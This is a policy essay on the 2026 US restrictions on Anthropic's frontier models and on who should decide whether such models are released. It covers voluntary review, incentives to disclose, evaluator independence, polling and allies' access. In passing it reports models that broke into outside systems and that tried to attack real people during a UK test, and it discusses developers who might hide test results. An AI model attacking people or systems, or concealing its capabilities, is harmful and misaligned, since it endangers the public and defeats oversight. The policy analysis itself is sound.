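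Flexibility matters too, because a fixed rule would soon be out of date. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) quotes its scholar Kristian Stout, who praised Trump for treating AI as a security problem without demanding a "federal permission slip" for every model. But on the day Trump signed the order, Stout also warned that a review built on classified benchmarks was "exactly the sort of thing that can grow teeth later". Officials might one day use it to pressure developers over lawful content. The export controls on Anthropic followed ten days later.

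The argument for keeping the test itself secret is strong. If officials published the benchmark, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. The argument is much weaker for the rest of the framework. The White House could publish what counts as a fail, how long the review lasts and how a developer can request another one, all without revealing the test questions.

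The last part of the defence is that the companies consented. They did help to negotiate the framework, and a White House spokeswoman called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", in a statement quoted by IAPP. But the companies in those talks were mainly large ones, which have the staff to deal with several security agencies at once and may not mind if smaller rivals struggle. They cannot consent on behalf of a start-up that has never seen the document, or a hospital that officials leave off a partner list.

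### What could a company refuse?

Whether a company's consent to review is real depends on what happens if it refuses. Suppose a police officer asks a shopkeeper to close early for a parade. Closing is voluntary if the shopkeeper can say no and keep selling, but much less so if the officer shut down the shop next door last week after its owner said no.

A developer can refuse to cooperate by not asking whether its model is covered, keeping the model to itself until launch, launching to everyone at once, or insisting on a customer whom officials distrust. Trump attached no penalty to any of these choices. No large developer appears to have publicly tried the first two since June, so their consequences are unknown, but there is some evidence about the other two. The White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over a single South Korean customer, and it imposed them after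 Anthropic left Fable 5 online. One official told Politico, in a passage that IAPP quotes, that the administration had first spent hours "begging them" to cooperate, and by that official's account it issued the order because Anthropic refused.

The order against Anthropic also followed a report of a specific flaw. A developer whose model has no known flaw might be able to refuse review more safely, although Kessler did not make that distinction.

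Delay is expensive even without a formal penalty. Willison (2026) quotes Ball's explanation that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. For illustration, suppose a model earns $100 million a week for the 20 weeks it stays at the frontier. A two-week limited preview costs the developer at most $200 million. If the developer refuses and officials suspend the model for ten weeks, it loses $1 billion. Agreeing to the preview therefore has the lower expected cost whenever the developer puts the chance of a suspension above 20%.

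The developer's chance of winning in court hardly affects that sum, because a ruling might come after the 20 weeks are over. A threat can therefore work even if officials could not legally carry it out for long. This is why doubts about whether the June order was legal did not make the next request much easier to refuse.

Even if OpenAI felt threatened, it may have had other reasons to agree. It shared some of the government's uncertainty about the model, and it was in no danger of losing customers to Fable 5, which was offline.

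Other critics complain that the review is too weak. In Just Security's account of the executive order, a voluntary system cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", such as a reckless company or one under a foreign adversary's control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. The review can be hard for some companies to refuse and still too weak for others, because officials' leverage depends on what a company stands to lose. The informal system puts the most pressure on companies that were already cooperating, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which run their models on servers that they can be told to switch off and have a great deal of revenue at risk. A developer in another country that publishes its weights has far less to fear from BIS.

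### Will companies still report bad news?

Officials depend on developers to tell them about dangers, and the events of 2026 gave developers reasons to be less frank. In April, Anthropic warned that Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws and held the model back. The government then took an interest in Anthropic's customer list, and in June it restricted the next version. Some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for raising the alarm. David Sacks said that Amodei had come to Washington, "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" and "got everyone really worried", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Sacks conceded that there was some truth in the warning.

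Another developer might conclude that it should describe its next model more modestly. It could do so without lying, because companies choose most of their own tests and write their own thresholds. A developer worried about the result might skip the hardest hacking test or run it after the launch. Writing less down may also leave it with less to explain. The Congressional Research Service notes that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to break its safeguards.

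Fear of restriction can also make companies disclose more. If officials treat silence as a sign of guilt, a developer with a safe model has good reason to show it to them. Kessler's warning may encourage early access in this way. But a developer can give access to a model and still withhold what it knows about it. Government testers can find some dangers in 30 days, while others show up only in the developer's usage logs, in versions of the model without safeguards, or in the doubts of its engineers.

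Aviation regulators faced a similar problem. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported promptly this way, although the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots report their mistakes because NASA, unlike the FAA, cannot ground them. Under the executive order, by contrast, the Commerce Department helps to design the framework for early access and also contains BIS, which can restrict the models.

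### Fair treatment and compliance

Research suggests that whether people follow rules depends on how authorities make decisions as well as on the penalty. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984, and about half of them again a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to obey the law, and that this mattered more than their perceived risk of getting caught. Their view of the authorities depended heavily on whether police and judges had treated them fairly, even when the outcome went against them.

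Officials handled Anthropic badly by that standard, since they gave it little time to answer and no detailed written reasons. But Tyler asked individuals about offences such as speeding and littering. A company with lawyers, shareholders and a billion-dollar launch may be guided more by self-interest.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite studied companies more directly. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they recommend that regulators start with persuasion and move up a pyramid of increasingly severe measures only when a company does not cooperate. Persuasion works because the severe measures are available, so Kessler was not wrong to remind companies that BIS has tools. The administration also rewarded cooperation. OpenAI got its general release within two weeks, and Anthropic got its models back after changing its safeguards.

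The June order fits the rest of the theory poorly. Officials went from phone calls to a worldwide licence requirement in a day, skipping the middle of the pyramid, where they might have issued a written warning or limited cyber requests. A company also needs to know what counts as cooperation, and it cannot if the rules are secret or unfinished. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend letting public interest groups see what the regulator sees, to keep the regulator and the industry from becoming too close. The White House has shown its framework to large companies but refused to publish it.

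Some evidence suggests that these ideas apply to organisations. Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found in 1994 that Australian nursing homes did better at later inspections when their managers felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Nursing homes and AI developers have little in common, but both know far more about their own failings than an inspector can discover on a visit.

Only a few episodes show how AI companies themselves behave, and they support different conclusions. After the June order, Anthropic promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and over the summer it disclosed several incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. The Center for American Progress mentions numerous disclosures of this kind. Companies are plainly still disclosing problems. But Anthropic made its promise while its models were under a licence requirement, and nobody can count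 the warnings that a company decided not to write.

The government has apparently unpublished records that would help settle the question. It knows how long before each launch the developer first made contact, and how many of each model's problems the developer reported before government testers found them. If those figures fell after June, that would suggest developers had become more guarded.

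## Should companies, officials, independent experts or legislatures decide?

A legislature should decide how much danger is too much, and officials should apply its rule to particular models after hearing from outside testers. Companies should stay free to hold back their own products. None of these groups has a good claim to make the whole decision. The people who know a model best also profit from it. Elected legislators have the clearest right to decide, but they know less and act slowly.

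To compare their claims, suppose a developer finishes a model that is very good at designing viruses for gene therapy. The developer's biologists estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will use it to start an epidemic within a year. A government laboratory estimates the chance at 1 in 500. Both teams are competent and have seen the same tests.

### Companies that hold back their own models

Companies already restrict some models without being ordered to. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, whom AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) calls "a vetted group of defensive partners". On 30 September Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now and give it only a limited release, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

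Anthropic went further on 30 November, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on improving later ones, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

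A company can do all this faster than a government, because it needs no statute or hearing. It can also reasonably act on weaker evidence than a state would need, since it mostly gives up its own sales. In the virus case, the developer could decide that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic is too high and withhold the model.

But a company's leaders know only what their staff are willing to tell them. A week after OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to its safety committees in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety researchers "see risks before anyone else" and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They were one side in a dispute with their employer, but such fear would weaken any company's claim to know best.

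The profit motive is a more familiar problem with letting companies decide. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a share sale before its stock market debut on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Eleven days after the debut, the company announced its pause, and its shares rose (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors either expected the pause to cost little or valued a reputation for caution. This episode therefore doesn't show what Anthropic would do if holding back a model seriously hurt its business.

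Opinions of Anthropic's record differ. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Karpf (2026) accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's worry is sincere but points out that he was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

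Even a sincere company can restrain only itself. If the developer in the virus case holds its model back, a rival may release a similar one a few months later. Amodei, quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), draws the same conclusion: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

### Does owning a model settle who may use it?

A company has a good claim to refuse customers because it owns its models. Nobody has a general right to use Anthropic's models, and a company that is free to withhold a product from everyone can usually offer it to only a few.

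Mythos is a harder case because it finds flaws in software that other people depend on. If Anthropic gives it to one bank but not another, the first can repair its systems before attackers get a similar tool, while the other has to wait. Anthropic also bears some responsibility for how soon attackers get one. Amodei concedes that being ahead in AI "also accelerates the field".

A short list of users was still a reasonable way to begin. Each new user gives attackers another possible way to gain access, and defenders would lose their head start if attackers could use the model too. But these reasons don't justify any particular choice of users, and a company might favour its best customers or firms whose goodwill it needs.

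American law has long limited what owners in a similar position may do. In the 1870s a few firms controlled the Chicago grain elevators through which Midwestern farmers had to send their crops. Illinois capped what they could charge, and the owners objected that the elevators were private property. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court sided with the state, so the firms still owned the elevators but no longer had the final say over the terms of use.

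The comparison fits best while only one company has the tool, because the farmers had no other route to market. A bank that Anthropic turns away may soon be able to buy something similar elsewhere. Until then, Anthropic should publish how it decides who gets access, tell rejected applicants why, and put a water utility or the volunteers who maintain widely used free software ahead of a company that would merely pay more. If it won't, legislators have a good reason to set the terms themselves.

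### What officials know, and whom they favour

Officials can know things that no company does. A spy agency may learn that an ordinary-looking customer is working for a foreign military, and the suspicions about Anthropic's South Korean telecom customer may have come from such intelligence. In a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, OpenAI listed classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in defending against biological and other weapons among the things that only the government has.

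*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Fatima Faisal Khan, 2026), a line-by-line commentary on the blueprint, finds this claim incomplete. The government lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' talent. It also has no workable system for getting secret information to the people who test models.

Joseph Raz's test helps to show when officials' knowledge entitles them to obedience. Under this test, a company should obey officials if doing so would help it act on its own reasons better than following its own judgement would. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz adds that the answer can differ from person to person. A government's rules on drug safety may bind most people but not an expert pharmacologist, who understands drugs better than the officials do. The developer's biologists in the virus case could say they are in the pharmacologist's position.

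In reply, officials can also appeal to Raz, who argues that an authority can deserve obedience because it is less biased, even if it is no wiser. The biologists' employer profits from a release, while the government laboratory does not. An authority can also help people do together what each would fail to do alone. A developer that would like to wait, but fears that its rivals won't, therefore has its own reason to accept an authority that binds them all.

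None of this shows which estimate of the epidemic risk is better. To apply Raz's test properly, someone would have to compare the accuracy of each team's past predictions. Officials could start building a record of theirs by writing down, before each release, what they expect to go wrong and how likely it is. Without that record, their strongest claim to authority is that they are impartial, and they would lose that claim if they showed political favouritism.

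Officials can act quickly, as they did in June, but they can also use the same power to delay a critic's model or spare a friend's. Just Security described a suspicion that senior officials in this administration pick favourites for personal and political reasons. It also quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called the June order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". The suspicion is not proof, but even if it is mistaken, people who share it may ignore a true warning.

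Officials answer to an elected president, so they have a better democratic claim to decide than a company's executives. But people vote for a president on many issues at once, and they cannot punish a decision they never hear about. The need for speed justifies letting officials act first, provided someone outside the administration reviews the decision soon afterwards.

### Should independent evaluators advise or have a veto?

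Outside evaluators do not sell the model or answer to politicians. METR's blunt review of Anthropic's risk report in October suggests that at least some of them will criticise a company that gives them access. Since September Anthropic has also let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Their job is to report incidents, examine how the company trains its models and check whether it follows its own safety practices.

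Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that the law requires banks to have supervisors, and that banks face the threat of large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earns a fifth of what its staff earn will eventually apply to work there. Matching those salaries would require money from funders who have a stake in Anthropic.

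Karpf draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. An accountant who challenged Enron's figures put both payments at risk.

This is a good objection to evaluators whom a company invites and can dismiss, but a law could remove much of the problem. It could require companies to give evaluators access, fund the work through a fee on all frontier developers, let a public body assign the evaluators, and bar evaluators for a time from jobs at companies they have tested. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessor might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Such an assessor would need protection from political pressure rather than company pressure.

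The companies disagree about what should follow from an evaluation. OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could not block them, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan points out that the requirement would then bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that government officials be able to block a model after considering an assessment by outside evaluators.

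The philosopher David Estlund argues against giving experts the last word. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines a reply to an expert who claims a right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that you should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to take your cigarettes. Estlund holds that nobody has authority over others unless its justification is acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people can nearly always dispute who the experts are, or suspect that the experts share a bias.

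His argument is especially persuasive when experts disagree. If the law in the virus case said to follow the better team, the developer and the laboratory would argue about which team was better, probably with no agreed way to settle it. Estlund looks instead for a procedure that people can accept in advance and that does better than chance at finding the right answer. On this view, a jury's verdict has authority even when it is wrong. A panel of evaluators could have similar authority if a democratic law set out how to choose its members and what question they must answer.

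Estlund's argument leaves experts free to advise, and public advice can be powerful. In November 2020, ten of the eleven outside advisers on an FDA panel voted that the trial supporting aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was not good enough evidence that it worked. The eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the next June anyway, and three of the advisers resigned. But the vote was public, so doctors and insurers knew that the agency had gone against its advisers. Few patients ever received the drug, and its maker has since withdrawn it.

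Someone who thinks the FDA was wrong could reply that a veto would have stopped the drug at once. This reply is stronger for AI, because one release might do irreversible harm before public criticism had any effect. But evaluators with a veto would face the same uneven blame as officials, which could tempt them to delay useful models.

Evaluators should have a veto only over whether the developer completed the required tests and gave the testers enough access. This is a factual question that they are well placed to judge. They should publish their estimate of the danger as advice, and an official who goes against it should have to explain why. The choice between a 1 in 10,000 risk and a possible gene therapy depends on what people value, and a biologist's view on that should count for no more than anyone else's.

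### Why legislatures should set the limit

Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, gives a reason for everyone to have an equal say in such a choice. People who accept the same facts can still want different things. A parent whose child has a genetic disease may think a 1 in 500 risk of an epidemic worth taking, while a nurse who worked through the last pandemic may not. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Christiano argues that everyone is fallible and tends to see the common good in a way that suits their own interests, so giving one group more say publicly treats the others' interests as less important.

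Christiano does not want voters to settle technical questions. His 2012 essay describes expert opinion as a filter that removes policies no serious body of experts could support. In the virus case, experts have narrowed the risk to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500. Legislators could not honestly claim the risk was 1 in a billion, but they could decide that any risk above 1 in 1,000 was too high. They could also decide in advance what officials must do when, as here, the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the limit.

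In practice, legislatures fall well short of giving everyone an equal say, because companies can pay for lobbying and campaigns that most citizens can't afford. Anthropic, for example, has promised "substantial financial backing" for the policy proposals it published in June. Legislators also depend on companies for much of what they know about AI, so a company can influence a law just by writing the first draft.

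The more common complaint about legislatures is that they are slow. Amodei says AI can change completely in the years that Congress needs to pass a law. VandeHei and Allen noted that no new laws had passed by the start of December, eleven weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown in September. State legislatures have been quicker, and California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. Yet even the lead sponsors of those laws, in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), asked the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

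Congress has written a law that tells the FAA what to require of new aircraft, and the agency applies it without Congress voting on each one. Legislators could likewise set the limit for frontier models and name the official who enforces it, without meeting again for each new model. Their slowness is a reason to start early and to leave technical details to an agency. It is a weak reason to let officials choose the limit too, particularly when Congress has had since April to respond to Mythos.

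### What the companies and their critics want

The leading companies now say they should not make the final decision. OpenAI wrote in its June blueprint that democratic governments must set the rules, "not private companies acting alone". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Axios there is "no path forward without regulation". The companies still disagree about what the government should be able to stop.

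In June Amodei called for powers like the FAA's, which would let officials block a model or reverse its release if it failed safety tests. He asked that these powers be limited to four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that they come with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Two days later the government took his newest models offline under a law with no such limit or protection. A company facing regulation would want these safeguards, but they would also protect its rivals and customers.

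By the autumn Amodei wanted stronger measures. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that AI had advanced so fast since the summer that companies must slow down to let safety work catch up. In November he proposed letting the government block the training of some models as well as their release. He also proposed a speed limit to keep AI from designing its own successors without human guidance. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

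David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. He argued that compliance brings "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that businesses building small custom models cannot. For example, a $5 million audit would be negligible for Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up.

The strength of this objection depends on which companies the law covers. In October Sacks himself wrote of an earlier Anthropic draft that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that the draft counted any model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold will cover more small companies every year. Legislators could meet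 much of the objection by raising the threshold as frontier models use more computing. But they should not exempt small models entirely, because some can be dangerous and anyone can download and alter the open-weight ones.

Karpf also thinks that Anthropic's proposals suit Anthropic. But while Sacks uses the company's self-interest to argue against the rules it proposes, Karpf concludes that the government should write tougher ones without letting the industry shape them. Self-interest is a good reason to check a proposal carefully, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong.

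The companies also disagree about which legislature should decide. OpenAI's blueprint would build a federal law on the state laws and then stop states from regulating the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress blocked state regulation before CAISI had working tests, the state rules would disappear before anything could replace them. Amodei says that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they carelessly cause. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

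On 30 November OpenAI also called for a limit on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, presents this limit as a way to keep people in charge. VandeHei and Allen describe the idea as shared limits, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each one.

Some researchers want the state to act sooner and do more. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out several options, beginning with a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, leaving none to train new ones. In July, AI company employees made a more modest request, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI progress deliberately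 (Fortune, 2026). Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among those who signed the request.

### What the public thinks

More Americans would give the final say to the government than to the companies, but many are unsure. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults in June, while the order against Anthropic was in force, and asked for their "general view on AI safety disputes between the government and AI companies". In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 49% said the government should generally have the final say, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. The margin of error was 2.8 percentage points. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) chose the government at nearly the same rate, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

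Far more people, 80%, supported letting the federal government block an AI system. But Verasight's question described a system "found to pose a risk", and in a case like the June order people disagree about whether the system poses one. Verasight also asked a question closer to that dispute, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. Independent review before release had 89% support. Verasight did not offer independent experts as a choice in the question about the final say, so the poll cannot show whether people want them to advise or to decide.

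An earlier poll seems to favour companies. In February, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 US adults for ITIF, a technology think tank. Most thought companies should be allowed to set limits on AI (*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026). The two results are compatible. In February the company wanted to refuse some uses of its model, and in June it wanted to keep selling a model that officials considered unsafe. People may want both the company and the government to be able to restrict a model's use.

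People can want the government to have a power without trusting it to use that power well. In a May Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Yet a CBS News poll found that most Americans doubted government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately. Confidence also depends on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), based on a February survey, reports that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI.

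The 49% who told Verasight that the government should have the final say were not necessarily endorsing how the president's own officials had just used that power in June 2026, because "the government" can also mean Congress or the states. In an older Fox News poll, half of voters wanted state governments (26%) or Congress (24%) to oversee AI, while 28% chose the technology industry and only 11% chose the president.

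## What do allied countries lose, and what say should they have?

Americans who dislike how their government restricts AI models can vote against the president or lobby Congress. A hospital in Leeds or a bank in Paris can do neither, although the June order applied to both. When US officials restrict a model that allied countries use, those countries have a good claim to an explanation, a warning and a part in the testing, but not to a veto.

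### Why the order made no exception for allies

Lutnick's licence requirement applied to both allies and adversaries, although US export controls usually sort countries by how much officials trust them. Since 2011 BIS has let companies send many sensitive items to a group of friendly countries without an individual licence, and the group now includes Britain, Japan and India. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule exempted 18 allies, including Japan but not India, from its tightest limits. Lutnick could have included a similar list in his letter.

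The British government under Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied the White House for an exemption over the weekend after the order, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that administration officials indicated they were more likely to lift the order for everyone than for one country.

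For the first two weeks, officials had a decent reason to refuse British users an exemption, because it would have restored their access to models that Americans had lost too. Anthropic also had no reliable way to tell who was British.

That reason no longer applied to Mythos 5 after 26 June, when Lutnick restored access for a list of organisations. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Their foreign employees could also use the model, so a French engineer could have access at an American bank on the list but not at a French bank. Officials had evidently decided that a user's nationality did not matter if they trusted the employer, but they did not explain why no foreign employer could earn the same trust.

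### What foreign users lost

Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the order took it away days later. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. The order lasted eighteen days, but ENISA waited about three months to start testing. It is unclear how much of that delay the order caused, because the talks had already been slow.

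Legion, a start-up that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its software developers in Canada had lost access to both models. SC Magazine UK quotes the lawyer Fiona Phillips, who contrasts the order with semiconductor controls, which companies generally know about in advance and can arrange their contracts around. Legion had no chance to do this, and a company with staff in several countries now has to consider that an American order could suddenly stop part of its team from working.

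Other claims of harm are harder to assess. The Next Web describes British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers whose tools stopped working without warning, and Axios refers to allies whose cyber capabilities "were stunted by the loss". Neither gives a figure for the harm, and the hospitals had access to Fable 5 for only three days.

Nobody appears to have published when foreign members of Project Glasswing got Mythos 5 back. The government withdrew the licence requirement that had legally barred them on 30 June. Two days later, Chatham House wrote that Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to international partners, which suggests that officials still had a say in who could return.

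### Did British testers keep their access?

The UK AI Security Institute was one of the few organisations that tested both models before launch. Its work directly protects people in Britain. In April it found that an earlier Mythos model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the government, with its National Cyber Security Centre, had used the institute's tests to advise companies on their defences.

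In the same debate, a member of the Lords said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards before launch and that Anthropic released the models anyway. The minister confirmed only that the institute had tested the models. Even if the claim is right, it does not show that Anthropic ignored a warning, because companies ask for such tests to find and fix weaknesses.

The minister did not say whether the institute still had access four days after the order. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute was allowed to test Mythos 5 while the model was limited to selected American organisations, but gives no dates. The institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, when the model tried to attack real people during one of the tests, so it either kept its access or regained it within weeks. Whether it had access between 12 and 26 June is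 not public.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first, though comparable American organisations had access. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no reason. The British government avoided criticising the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone", according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

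Three weeks later the White House was openly involved. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

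A short head start for American defenders is a reasonable aim. But British testers look for dangers and report them, and Americans also use much of the software they would help protect. The US also benefits from their skill. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by The Next Web, says the British institute has more capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The reversal seems to have had an effect, since the institute later tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

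Conner noted that outsiders do not know whether the unpublished US framework limits sharing with other governments. But the events of September and October show that US officials can stop sharing with a request and allow it again a few weeks later. Whatever is in the framework, British testers therefore have access for as long as American officials are willing to allow it.

### What other governments said

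The British minister told the Lords it was "not for me" to comment on American export control decisions, and said only that the government was in touch with Washington. Narayan spoke more generally about dependence, and said AI capability was now the central question for British security.

At the G7 summit in Evian, France, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, more bluntly compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure depends on one provider. The comparison is apt in that a single failure can reach many organisations at once. But most of Anthropic's customers could switch to another model within minutes in June, whereas banks in 2008 had no alternative.

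The summit settled nothing. RUSI reports that European leaders met Trump, Amodei and the heads of other AI companies there but did not discuss the order. Chatham House describes attempts to negotiate a scheme to make certain countries trusted partners. The day before the 17 June meeting with the companies, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that no G7 ally would get the models. Human Events is a partisan American outlet, but its account fits what the British government was told.

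Singapore's government gave the most detailed official answer. A member of parliament asked how the country would secure access to frontier models and how large a lag behind the frontier it could accept. In a written reply on 7 July, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), said that frontier models help with advanced research and cybersecurity but account for a small share of demand, and that capable models were already available for most uses. It expected export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access, and planned to work with several providers. The reply is a useful correction to the more alarmed reactions, though a small country that cannot build its own frontier model also has reason to play down what it lacks.

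Commentators outside government were more critical. In India, Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that American oversight has shifted from protecting the public towards strengthening the nation, leaving other countries uncertain who will get access. Some analysts think Britain should expect worse. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wrote that any British strategy relying on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "is unserious", because Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, American officials may see a network of foreign testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology.

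### Are outsiders owed reasons?

Foreigners may be owed an explanation even though they do not vote in American elections and hardly anyone thinks they should. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), the philosopher Arash Abizadeh argues that a state must justify its use of force to everyone it coerces, including foreigners it turns away at its border. The philosopher David Miller replied in 2010 that stopping people from doing one particular thing is not coercion if they keep enough other options. By Miller's standard, the June order hardly coerced a British hospital, which could keep using Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

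A government can have a duty to give reasons to people it affects but does not coerce. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) that governments have obligations to foreigners because their decisions routinely affect people who have no vote. In his account, a government may still put its own citizens first, but it must consider how its decision would affect foreigners and hear them before it decides.

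A trade dispute shows how countries can obtain a fairer process without having a vote on another country's law. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries whose fishing boats did not protect sea turtles, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim but ruled against the way US officials had applied the ban, because they had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others, and had given rejected countries no hearing and no written reasons. The US changed its procedure, kept the ban and won a second ruling in 2001.

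The ruling shows that a state can explain itself to foreigners without giving up control. But it does not bind officials who restrict AI models, because it rested on a trade treaty, and trade treaties make exceptions for national security.

Defenders of the order can reply that a government's first duty is to protect its own people. Few people think an American company should be free to sell missiles to any friendly buyer, and a government doesn't have to negotiate with the buyer before blocking a sale. In March 2021, Italy blocked a shipment of about 250,000 Covid vaccine doses to Australia because Italians were dying and doses were short. The decision annoyed many Australians, but it was easy to understand.

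This reply is persuasive about priority, but it does not justify withholding the reasons for a restriction. Italy published its reasons, which included the shortage in Europe and the low risk in Australia at the time. The vaccine was also scarce, so a dose given in Sydney could not be given in Rome, whereas a British hospital can repair its software with Mythos 5 without depriving an American hospital of the model.

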